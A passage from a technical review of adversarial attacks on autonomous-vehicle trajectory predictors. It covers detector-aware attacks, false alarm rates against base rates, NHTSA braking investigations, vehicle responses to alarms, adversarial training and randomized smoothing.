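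|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.115 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Position shifts of less than 0.9 m | 4.045 | 53 | 0.7% |
| The same, with statistical limits as in Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 | 49 | 0.7% |
| Position shifts of less than 0.9 m, with vehicle limits | 1.030 | 1.7 | 1.4% |
| The same, with future motion constrained | 0.250 | 0.9 | 2.1% |

An acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of free fall, so a basic physical check would stop the most harmful attacks in this test. The statistical limits did little because the recordings included simulated crashes, whose extreme accelerations loosened the limits.

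The result of 0.250 metres understates the residual harm. It came from a search that aimed to maximise average error. When the team aimed to maximise the error at the final position instead, under the same constraints, the average error was more than twice as high, at 0.581 metres.

The ranking also depends on how harm is measured. The attack with the largest forecast error had the lowest predicted collision rate, because many of the forecasts made under that attack placed the turning car well away from the autonomous vehicle. The differences in collision rate are small and come from one type of junction, but they show that a defence can reduce forecast error without making a collision less likely.

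Another attack in the same study hid a real collision course. In about 72% of cases, the attacking car was on course to hit the autonomous vehicle, but the predictor rarely forecast a collision. The forecast covered only the last 1.2 seconds, leaving little or no time to react. The largest shift in the observed positions averaged 5 to 7 centimetres, comparable to measurement noise.

A detector that examines history trajectories can find almost nothing abnormal in this attack, because the danger comes from what the car does next. The same is true of any driver who behaves normally and then suddenly turns into another car's path, so even a perfect detector of abnormal histories would not prevent all harm.

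### What happened in image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered detector-aware attackers earlier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Some of the methods had done well against existing attacks, but Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten with attacks whose objectives took the detector into account.

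Testing against such attackers can still give unreliable results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had tried to account for attackers who knew about the defence. The original tests had used attacks that were too weak, like the older trajectory search in Cao and colleagues' comparison.

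Tramèr (2022) also proved, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that a detector that works for all changes up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large, although the classifier may need an impractical amount of computing. For 11 of the 13 detectors he examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. Those claims were therefore more likely to reflect weak tests than a breakthrough.

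A similar argument applies to trajectories if the attack does not change the car's real future path. Suppose that an ordinary trajectory $x$ raises no alarm, and that every trajectory within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it either raises an alarm or gives a forecast error of at most $\delta$. The steps are then:

1. The attacker replaces $x$ with a trajectory $x'$ no more than $\varepsilon/2$ away.
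2. The defender searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for any trajectory $x''$ that raises no alarm. At least one exists, because $x$ itself qualifies.
3. The defender uses the forecast for $x''$. Since $x''$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and raises no alarm, the forecast error is at most $\delta$.

The detector therefore yields a predictor that withstands shifts of up to $\varepsilon/2$. A designer's claim that no undetected shift of up to 0.4 metres noticeably raised ADE would imply a predictor that withstands shifts of 0.2 metres. Zhang and colleagues raised the ADE of existing predictors by 86% with shifts that small, so the claim would need unusually strong evidence.

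In other respects, trajectories are less like images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, while a nuScenes history contains eight coordinates and an Argoverse history contains 40. The laws of motion also link successive positions, so an attacker has far fewer ways to hide a change. Slightly altering a picture of a cat does not change what it shows, but a slight change in a car's motion may be a real sign that it is about to turn. An attack on the predictor therefore succeeds only if the car then does something other than what its motion suggests.

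However, a smaller input is also easier for an attacker to search. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of their output-only attack to its small, tightly constrained search space.

Defenders can use the same advantage to measure residual harm. A history of four positions has three intervals, and a defender can describe the car's motion in each with an acceleration and a curvature, which makes six numbers. Testing ten values of each number would take a million forecasts per scene, which is feasible in a laboratory. A grid this coarse could miss the worst trajectory but would be a useful check on other searches. For the 19 intervals of an Argoverse history, this would take $10^{38}$ forecasts, so researchers would still have to rely on incomplete searches.

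### How much a detector limits the attacker

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if attackers know about it, because it forces them to choose less harmful trajectories. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this by varying how far their attack could move each position on Apolloscape:

| | Shifts of up to 1 m | Shifts of up to 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 86% |
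| Increase in FDE | 206% | 80% |
| Average deviation sideways | 2.49 m | 1.31 m |
| Average deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.40 m |
| Deviations larger than half a lane | 53.6% | 27% |

Cutting the permitted shift by 80% reduced the increase in ADE by 64%. Deviation along the road fell by 78%, but sideways deviation, which can make a car appear to change lanes, fell by only 47%. More than a quarter of deviations still exceeded half a lane width.

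This experiment only approximates what a detector would do. The researchers could measure each shift because they had the original trajectory, but a vehicle observes only the trajectory that the attacker produced. A detector therefore cannot directly enforce a limit of 0.2 metres. It limits some kinds of motion much more than others.

For example, suppose a detector samples positions twice per second and raises an alarm when the variance of acceleration exceeds 1 m²/s⁴. Positions that alternate ahead of and behind the true path by an amount $A$ have a variance of $256A^2$, so the detector permits an alternation of about 6 centimetres. A smooth sway of amplitude $A$ with a period of three seconds has a variance of about $8A^2$, so the detector permits about 35 centimetres. It does not limit a steady sideways drift. An attacker who knows about the detector would therefore search for harmful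 trajectories among the smooth ones.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would halve the permitted sway to about 18 centimetres. But 5 centimetres of measurement noise alone produces a variance of 0.24, so the detector would also flag many ordinary drivers. Zhang and colleagues' 20-centimetre attacks could use jerky motion, so their results do not show how much harm a smooth sway of 18 centimetres could do.

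A detector-aware test would answer that question. Researchers would first use benign trajectories to set the threshold, such as at a false alarm rate of 1%. They would then search for the most harmful trajectory that a real car could drive without raising an alarm, repeat the search with the detector switched off, and report both results. If the worst average error were 7 metres without the detector and 3 metres with it, the detector would have reduced the measured harm by 4 metres. Repeating the test at several false alarm rates would show how many more false alarms each further reduction in harm requires.

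The test should use several search methods and report the worst result, since a single method can miss most of the harm. It should also check that the car can still drive the future path used to measure the forecast error. Finally, it should measure the planner's response as well as that error.

Cao and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both give their attackers full access to the predictor. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A detector-aware test would apply the same principle to the detector. An attacker could learn about the detector by buying a vehicle that uses it, or could build a similar detector and hope that the attack transfers. Adversarial trajectories often transfer between predictors, but researchers would need to test whether trajectories that evade one detector also evade another.

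## False alarms against missed attacks

Changing a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Take again the invented detector with Gaussian scores that average 0 for benign trajectories and 2 for adversarial ones, both with a standard deviation of 1:

| Alarm threshold | False alarm rate | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84% |
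| 4 | 0.003% | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 100 but raises the share of missed attacks from 16% to 84%. A threshold of 1 would produce the fewest errors if half of all trajectories were adversarial. On a road, benign trajectories vastly outnumber adversarial ones, so false alarms would far outnumber correct ones at that threshold.

### Why most alarms would be false

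Precision, the share of alarms that real attacks cause, depends on the detection rate $d$, the false alarm rate $f$ and the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The acceleration-variance rule of Zhang and colleagues detects 88% of attacks but also flags 27% of benign trajectories. If one trajectory in 10,000 is adversarial, a million trajectories include 100 attacks. The rule catches 88 of them and flags about 270,000 benign trajectories, so only about one alarm in 3,000 is real.

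Catching the remaining 12 attacks would barely help, since one alarm in 2,700 would then be real. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. The next table keeps the detection rate at 88% and shows how many alarms the detector raises for each real one:

| Base rate | False alarm rate 27% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31 | 2.1 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,069 | 115 | 2.1 |
| 1 in a million | 307,000 | 11,400 | 115 |

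Most alarms are real only if the false alarm rate is lower than the base rate of attacks multiplied by the detection rate. Nobody has measured the base rate, so a developer cannot know whether a detector meets this condition.

### False alarms per hour

An autonomous vehicle that tracks 20 other vehicles and checks each one every second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. At a false alarm rate of 27%, about 19,400 would be false alarms. If the 20 results were independent, at least one vehicle would be flagged 99.8% of the time. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds.

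A base rate of one in 10,000 is probably far too high for ordinary driving, because by the same arithmetic it implies about seven adversarial trajectories an hour. If a vehicle encountered one three-second attack in 1,000 hours, the base rate would be about one in 24 million.

To average one false alarm per 100 hours, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 7 million. Existing datasets are too small to verify such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about $3/n$. Jiao and colleagues describe Argoverse 1 as containing more than 30,000 driving scenarios. Raising no false alarms on 30,000 independent benign trajectories would therefore rule out rates above one in 10,000, but a rate of one in 10,000 would still produce seven false alarms an hour. Ruling out rates above one in 7 million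 would take about 300 hours of driving with 20 vehicles in view and no false alarms.

These decisions are not independent in practice. The variance rule was tested on three-second trajectories, so at one decision per second, successive trajectories overlap by two seconds. A driver who accelerates unevenly may also look suspicious for minutes.

Correlation leaves the average number of flagged decisions unchanged but groups them into fewer episodes. If each false alarm lasts for ten decisions, 19,400 flagged decisions form about 1,940 episodes. To limit episodes to one per 100 hours, the detector would need a false alarm rate of one in 720,000 instead of one in 7 million. But a second alarm about the same car adds little evidence, and testing requires more recordings because each contains fewer independent examples.

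### The false alarm rates behind published scores

Jiao and colleagues do not report false alarm rates, but their F1 scores make an estimate possible. They fix the detection rate at $R = 0.8$, and rearranging the definition of F1 gives the precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}.$$

The contrastive detector has an F1 score of 0.81 for random attacks on Argoverse 1, so its precision is 0.82. If a share $q$ of the test trajectories are attacks, the false alarm rate is

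$$f = R\,\frac{q}{1-q}\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

The near-chance results of the TS2Vec baseline suggested that $q$ is about a quarter. Its F1 scores of 0.38 to 0.41 are consistent with this, since they correspond to a precision of 25% to 28%. If $q$ is a quarter, the contrastive detector's false alarm rate is about 6%. The estimate rises from 4% to 7% as $q$ goes from 20% to 28%.

The next table applies the same inference to other results on Argoverse 1, assuming that a quarter of the trajectories in every test were attacks:

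| Detector | Random attacks | Lateral attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on the contrastive code | 6% | 1% |
| Support vector machine on the ten-number code | 18% | 3% |
| Reconstruction, with no attacks in training | 22% | 29% |
| Support vector machine on accelerations | 45% | 49% |

The best detector for random attacks would raise about 4,200 false alarms an hour with 20 vehicles in view. At a base rate of one in 10,000, about one in 730 of its alarms would be real. The reconstruction detector and the variance rule have similar false alarm rates.

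The contrastive detector has a ROC AUC of 0.93 for random attacks, which sounds much better than 4,200 false alarms an hour. Jiao and colleagues warn that this measure can be too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. The curve covers false alarm rates from 0 to 1, so rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of its width. Catching every attack in that range instead of none would add at most 0.001 to the ROC AUC.

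Detectors that behave very differently can have the same ROC AUC. The hypothetical Gaussian detector described above has a ROC AUC of 0.92. So does a second hypothetical detector that gives 84% of attacks a higher score than any benign trajectory but cannot distinguish the other 16% from normal driving.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate, Gaussian detector | Detection rate, second detector |
|---|---|---|
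| 10% | 76% | 86% |
| 1% | 37% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 84% |
| 1 in 7 million | 0.1% | 84% |

Only the second detector would be useful at one false alarm per 100 hours. Researchers could show the difference by reporting the detection rate at a few very low false alarm rates, using enough benign trajectories to measure such low rates reliably.

### When an alarm is worth raising

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error causes. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a timely alarm would have prevented. An alarm is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent about trajectory $x$ exceeds the expected cost of raising the alarm:

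$$P(\text{attack} \mid x)\, C_M > P(\text{benign} \mid x)\, C_F.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{attack})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})} > \frac{C_F}{C_M} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable this trajectory is under attack than in benign driving. On the right, the odds against an attack multiply the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. This table gives the ratio that a trajectory must exceed:

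| Base rate | Miss costs the same as a false alarm | Miss costs 100 times as much | Miss costs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 10,000 | 100 |

For the Gaussian detector, a score of $s$ has a likelihood ratio of $e^{2s-2}$. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a base rate of one in 100 calls for a threshold of about 1, at which the detector catches 84% of attacks. A base rate of one in 10,000 raises the threshold to 3.3 and lowers the detection rate to 10%. At one in a million, the threshold is 5.6 and the detector catches about one attack in 6,400. Two developers who use the same detector and agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm could therefore choose very different thresholds if they disagree about how common attacks are.

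The base rate may also change once the detector is in use. Attackers might give up if it works well, or they might concentrate on one victim or junction, and attacks would be much more common there than in traffic overall.

The rule also helps judge an alarm when the trajectory's exact score is unknown. The variance rule is 0.88 / 0.27 = 3.3 times as likely to flag an adversarial trajectory as a benign one. If one in 10,000 trajectories is adversarial, acting on an alarm makes sense only if a miss is at least 3,070 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the contrastive detector, the inferred false alarm rate gives a ratio of about 14, so a miss must be at least 730 times as harmful.

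### Unnecessary braking on the road

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the vehicle responds. Braking is the response best documented on real roads, since the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several automated systems for braking without good reason. None of these cases is known to involve an attack or a trajectory anomaly detector.

The robotaxi company Cruise had a fleet of 1,194 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers 7,632 hard-braking events and concludes that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) identifies eight collisions that may be related to the hard braking. The company disputes NHTSA's conclusion and claims that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

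Poor motion prediction was one cause of the unexpected braking. Cruise explains that its software could brake if it wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist that suddenly approached from behind. Other causes were less precise sensing at close range and a mistaken reaction to something ahead.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem in a fleet of 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes four collisions in part to hard braking. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard".

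The outcome was milder in Tesla cars with a driver at the wheel. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 25,900 reports of unexpected braking among 695,000 cars, but no collisions. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, a deceleration of 1.5 to 9 m/s². They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a driverless taxi. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but noted that it had not ruled out a defect.

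A driver at the wheel does not always prevent harm. In an investigation of emergency braking in Honda Accord and CR-V cars, NHTSA received 1,294 complaints and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents across all its sources. These are allegations, and Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the system. In July 2026, however, Honda acknowledged in its *Product Update* (2026) that software programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration in some of these models. In a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA lists 475 reports, including three crashes and eight injuries.

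Sudden braking can also hurt people inside the vehicle. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a September 2026 TechCrunch report that sudden stops were the most common cause of injury to people testing autonomous vehicles. TechCrunch used workplace-injury records, which it described as somewhat incomplete.

These records cannot be combined into one crash rate. The Tesla and Honda figures depend on who chose to complain. Cruise's 7,632 events come from vehicle data, but NHTSA selected them by measures such as deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate. The Cruise data give roughly one crash per 763 hard-braking events, but the rate for unnecessary braking alone could be higher or lower.

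### The harm of a missed attack

Evidence about missed attacks comes from experiments, mostly as individual cases. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker fakes braking by varying their car's speed slightly while driving about 10 metres ahead of the victim. The average forecast error towards the rear rises from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, and one forecast path shrinks to half its original length. The victim's planner then decides to slow down. The team expects anything from a drop in speed to a collision, depending on the distance between the cars.

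In this case, as in the fake lane change that led to a planned deceleration of 12 m/s², the direct harm is unnecessary braking. A false alarm causes the same harm if the vehicle responds by braking. Braking after a correct alarm would not prevent this harm either, so $C_M$ could be close to zero for these attacks unless the vehicle has a better response.

When an attack hides a real manoeuvre, by contrast, a correct alarm could give the victim time to brake. In the hidden lane change that Zhang and colleagues describe, a car at 15 m/s would travel nearly 38 metres during the 2.5-second delay. Schumann and colleagues found hidden collision courses, which could be more serious, in about 72% of simulated cases. That figure counts paths that would cross if the victim did not react, so it probably overstates the share of crashes.

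A rough calculation can assume that every missed attack causes a crash, that an alarm always prevents it, and that braking for a false alarm causes an equally severe crash once in 763 times, as in the Cruise ratio. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an alarm is then worthwhile if its likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999 / 763, or about 13. The contrastive detector, at about 14, roughly breaks even, and the variance rule, at 3.3, does more harm than good. At a base rate of one in a million, the required ratio is 1,310, and both detectors fall far below it. These assumptions favour the detector, since many attacks would fail or cause only braking, but even so the results do not support hard braking as a routine response to an alarm.

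### Which road users detectors wrongly flag

False alarms affect some road users more than others. The variance rule tends to flag drivers who often change their acceleration, as many do in stop-and-go traffic and at busy junctions. Learned detectors may flag normal driving in unfamiliar cities and weather, where De Vita and colleagues' detector tended to give higher scores.

Cyclists and motorcyclists are at particular risk from false alarms. They accelerate, turn and move through gaps differently from cars, so a detector trained mainly on cars may treat ordinary riding as rare. No study described here reports false alarm rates for riders, but the robotaxi recalls show that automated systems already misjudge riders. According to NHTSA (2025), a Zoox vehicle could brake hard if, for example, a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. If a false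 alarm about a rider close behind made the vehicle brake hard, the rider could hit it.

An average false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of road user. Suppose that cyclists make up 2% of road users and cars the rest, and that a detector wrongly flags 20% of cyclists' trajectories but only 1% of cars'. The overall rate is 1.4%, close to the rate for cars, yet cyclists account for 29% of all false alarms. Test results should therefore give separate rates for each type of road user, place and traffic situation.

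### Reducing the number of false alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check only vehicles that could affect the autonomous vehicle's plan. If two of the 20 vehicles in view qualify, the detector makes 7,200 decisions an hour instead of 72,000. False alarms also fall about tenfold, provided those two vehicles behave like the rest.

The filter that selects which vehicles to check must not rely on forecasts alone. An attack that hides a lane change makes the attacker's car appear to stay clear of the victim's path, so a forecast-based filter could exclude the car that most needs checking. A safer filter would include every vehicle that could physically reach the planned path within the next few seconds. It would select more vehicles, especially in dense traffic, and so save less.

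The detector can also wait for repeated alarms. If alarms were independent, requiring three in a row from the variance rule would cut the false alarm rate from 27% to 2% and the detection rate from 88% to 68%. Reducing false alarms to one per 100 hours with 20 vehicles would require 12 alarms in a row, or 36 seconds of observation using three-second trajectories that do not overlap. The detector would then catch only 22% of attacks that lasted that long. Correlation between alarms would make these results worse, because a driver who triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another.

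Sequential detectors use repeated observations more efficiently, but their false alarms add up when they monitor many cars. With 20 cars in view, Guo and Su's 2025 detector would raise about one false alarm a minute.

Combining the two measures brings the best learned detector closer to the target. Its inferred false alarm rate is 6%, so it would raise about 210 false alarms an hour if it checked two vehicles every two seconds, the length of an Argoverse history. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about 0.7 an hour if the alarms were independent. That is still about 70 times the target of one per 100 hours. The detector would also catch only 51% of attacks, and an attack would have to last at least six seconds to be caught.

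A third option is to vary the threshold with context. Frequent changes of acceleration are normal at a junction but less common on an open motorway, so a higher threshold at junctions would remove many false alarms. The cost rule also supports adjusting the threshold for traffic behind the vehicle. If a cyclist close behind makes sudden braking ten times as harmful, the required likelihood ratio is also ten times as high.

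Attackers could exploit these adjustments by attacking at junctions, where the detector tolerates more unusual motion, or by placing a second car behind the victim to raise the threshold. Developers would therefore need to measure the detection rate in each context, particularly where the threshold is highest.

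## What the vehicle does after an alarm, and defences that need no alarm

Even a detector that catches every attack prevents no harm if its alarms don't change what the predictor or planner does. Most alarms in ordinary traffic are likely to be false, so the vehicle needs a response that does little harm when there is no attack. Other defences need no alarm because they make the predictor harder to mislead.

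### Smoothing the flagged trajectory

The mildest response changes only the predictor's input. Zhang and colleagues applied their averaging filter to every trajectory and then only to those that their acceleration-variance rule flagged. They also retrained the predictors on smoothed data with random perturbations added. The table shows the average change in prediction error for three predictors on Apolloscape:

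| Defence | Under attack | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth every trajectory | −13% | +28% |
| Smooth only flagged trajectories | −12% | +6% |
| Retrain with perturbations and smoothing | −26% | +11% |

Smoothing every trajectory harms normal forecasts because the predictors were trained on unsmoothed data. Smoothing only flagged trajectories avoids most of this harm and keeps nearly all the benefit.

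The detector's error rates roughly predict this result. It flags 88% of attacks and 27% of benign trajectories, so selective smoothing should provide 88% of the benefit and 27% of the harm:

$$0.88 \times 13\% = 11.4\%, \qquad 0.27 \times 28\% = 7.6\%.$$

The measured values were 12% and 6%. Exact agreement would be surprising, because the detection rates are for three-second trajectories and the prediction errors are for single forecasts. Smoothing may also do less harm to the benign trajectories that the rule flags than to others.

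By the same calculation, a perfect detector would reduce error under attack by only 13%, so the weak point is the smoothing rather than the detector. For the predictor GRIP++, whose ADE rose from 1.97 to 7.14 metres under attack, a 12% reduction leaves an error of 6.3 metres.

Selective smoothing also increases average error unless attacks are common. For GRIP++, the percentages imply that it reduces error by 0.86 metres per attack and adds 0.12 metres per benign trajectory, so average error falls only if more than about 12% of trajectories are adversarial. Average error is an incomplete measure because an attacker chooses a moment when the error is dangerous, but the small increase on benign trajectories affects every journey.

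Retraining did better under attack. In the fake lane change that had led to a planned deceleration of 12 m/s², it reduced the average leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The forecast still crossed the victim's path, but the required deceleration fell to 6 m/s².

### Stronger responses

The vehicle could instead replace the flagged car's forecast with a simple physics-based one, such as a straight line at constant speed. This avoids the neural network's weaknesses, but the result depends on how the vehicle estimates speed. If positions are recorded ten times per second and an attacker can shift each one by up to 0.2 metres, a forecast based on the last two positions could be wrong by 12 metres after three seconds. Fitting a line to two seconds of positions limits the error from those shifts to about 1.2 metres.

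If the alarm is false, the vehicle switches to the fallback and loses the predictor's ability to anticipate turns and braking. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds ends up 13.5 metres behind where a constant-speed forecast places it. An error that large could make an ordinary stop dangerous.

The vehicle could also keep the forecast but plan for a wider range of positions around it. The predictor's own uncertainty may not be a reliable guide to the width of this range. Guo and Su note that when a predictor fails, the forecast often still looks plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) pairs a detector of unfamiliar input with a separate network that estimates the prediction error. This estimate could set the width, although a network trained on ordinary errors might underestimate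 those an attacker causes.

Widening the range can also produce the braking that the attacker wants. Two cars 1.7 metres wide, centred in adjacent lanes 3.7 metres wide, have a 2-metre gap between them. The single-forecast attacks on Apolloscape caused an average sideways deviation of 2.49 metres. A range wide enough to cover that error would reach into the victim's lane, so the planner might brake for every flagged neighbour.

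Keeping more distance is safer but slow to take effect. At 15 m/s, increasing the gap to the car ahead from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds requires another 15 metres. If the vehicle drives 2 m/s slower than that car, this takes 7.5 seconds, too long to help with a three-second attack already under way. Slowing down also affects traffic behind. Schumann and colleagues (2026) observe that early autonomous vehicles were often overcautious and risked being hit from behind.

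Even gentle caution becomes a burden if false alarms are frequent. If false alarms occurred independently, once every five seconds on average, and each triggered ten seconds of caution, the vehicle would drive cautiously about 86% of the time.

Guo and colleagues suggest handing control back to a human driver when the vehicle enters unfamiliar conditions. This could work for a slow change, such as worsening weather, but at 15 m/s the vehicle travels 75 metres if the driver needs five seconds to take over. A driverless taxi would have to rely on a remote operator. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo vehicle that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The incident delayed the trip by more than ten minutes.

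A vehicle that stops relying on its forecasts needs another safe plan ready. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) designs the detector and the response together. It restricts a robot's normal plans so that a safe fallback always remains available. It sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses calibration data to control the error rate. This gives a safety guarantee for the whole system, which a detection rate alone cannot provide. But such guarantees normally require new data to resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can deliberately make it differ.

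### Attackers who provoke alarms

If the vehicle brakes after an alarm, an attacker can make it brake by triggering the detector. This is easier than misleading the predictor, because the attacker doesn't need a model of the predictor and the motion doesn't have to look normal. Driving unevenly could be enough to trigger the variance rule. An attacker who can falsify tracks could also make an innocent car appear suspicious.

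The residual harm $H(\tau)$, the worst outcome an attacker can cause without raising an alarm, does not include this option. Let $H_{\text{alarm}}$ be the worst outcome once an alarm has triggered the response. An attacker can choose between the two, so the worst outcome overall is

$$\max\big(H(\tau),\, H_{\text{alarm}}\big).$$

The detector reduces the worst outcome only if both values are below the harm that an attacker could cause without a detector.

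Wan and colleagues show that attackers can exploit cautious rules in driving software, although they did not test anomaly detectors. They searched for harmless-looking objects that would make a planner give up a manoeuvre it should have completed. They found nine vulnerabilities in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulated case studies, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road made the vehicle stop permanently, and a car following behind made it abandon a necessary lane change.

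One remedy is to limit how long a single road user can keep the vehicle in a cautious state. Another is to require independent evidence, such as a conflict between sensors, before the vehicle brakes hard. Both limit the effect of deliberately triggering an alarm, but they also weaken the response to a real attack.

### Training the predictor on attacks

Adversarial training changes the predictor so that it forecasts well even when its input is adversarial. At each training step, a search finds the shift $\delta$ that causes the largest error, and the training algorithm then adjusts the predictor's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

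$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(X+\delta),\, Y\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because of the computation it adds to training and because it may not generalise to other attack goals. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it to predictors that generate several possible futures by random sampling. Random sampling obscures which shifts raise the error, so they used the most likely value instead of a random sample during the attack search. They also trained on unaltered trajectories, penalised large changes in the predictor's internal features, and added realistic synthetic driving data.

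They compared their method, RobustTraj, with earlier defences on nuScenes. The table shows ADE in metres for the predictor AgentFormer, with position shifts of up to 0.5 metres:

| Defence | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 |
| Smooth every trajectory | 2.40 | 4.43 |
| Smooth only flagged trajectories | 2.08 | 4.45 |
| Retrain with perturbations and smoothing | 2.17 | 4.14 |
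| Standard adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 |

RobustTraj cut error under attack by 46% and raised normal error by about 3%. Smoothing every trajectory cut error under attack by 13% but raised normal error by 29%. Selective smoothing kept the 13% reduction and raised normal error by 12%. These smoothing results closely match those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a different dataset and predictor.

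The additions to standard training mainly protected normal accuracy. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, adversarial training with only the improved attack search raised normal ADE by 27%. Using all the additions limited that increase to 4% and reduced error under attack only slightly further, from 3.88 to 3.69 metres.

The team also connected AgentFormer to a planner. Under attack, the planner had ten collisions with the original model and none with the RobustTraj version. This drop in collisions is more relevant to safety than a lower ADE, which the team calculated from the best of five forecasts, because a planner cannot identify the best forecast and may react to a wrong one.

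The attacks had a limit on position shifts but no stated limit on acceleration. At two positions per second, shifts that alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 metres add an acceleration of 8 m/s². Shifts of 1 metre add 16 m/s², which no ordinary car can produce. Some of the attacks may therefore be impossible to drive, and RobustTraj might do better or worse against smoother ones.

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses labels for driving intention and time headway to guide adversarial training. The design resembles the autoencoder in the group's anomaly detector, but the decoder predicts the future path instead of reconstructing the past one. If an attack makes the network classify a car going straight as turning left, training gives more weight to correcting the intention.

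The results for attacks that aim to maximise ADE vary by dataset:

| Dataset | ADE without an attack, before / after (m) | ADE under attack, before / after (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 1.43 / 1.75 | 5.17 / 3.51 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.79 / 1.20 | 4.52 / 2.67 |
| Apolloscape | 1.78 / 1.87 | 3.93 / 2.90 |

The method reduced error under attack by 26–41% but raised error on normal scenes by 5–52%. It did better against sideways attacks, cutting sideways error by 58–73%. Training on a mix of normal and adversarial scenes reduced the rise in normal-scene error on Argoverse 2 from 52% to 35%, but it also weakened the protection.

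Adversarial training, like a trained detector, has difficulty with unfamiliar attacks. Under attacks in any direction, a predictor trained on sideways attacks reduced ADE by 22%, compared with 37% for one trained on attacks in any direction. Training on attacks in any direction carried over better, reducing error under sideways attacks by 56%, compared with 64% after training on sideways attacks. The team's detectors also generalised better from attacks in any direction to sideways attacks than the reverse.

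### Averaging forecasts over random noise

Randomized smoothing can protect an existing predictor without retraining. Despite the name, it does not remove noise from the trajectory. It makes several copies of the history trajectory, adds different random noise to each, and averages the forecasts:

$$g(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_\theta(X+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

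An attack that depends on exact positions may work on the original trajectory but fail on most of the noisy copies, so its effect on the average is smaller.

Schumann and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 20 copies. They used the predictors Trajectron++ and ADAPT on L-GAP, a set of left turns from a driving simulator, and rounD, which contains recordings of German roundabouts. Their attacks obeyed vehicle limits and constrained the car's later motion. The noise affected either the positions or the acceleration and steering that produce them. The table shows ADE in metres before and after smoothing, using the type of noise that worked more consistently for each predictor, at the lowest noise level and without retraining:

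| Predictor and dataset | Noise added to | Without an attack | Attack with shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 0.47 / 0.47 | 2.06 / 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls | 1.17 / 1.16 | 2.95 / 1.43 |
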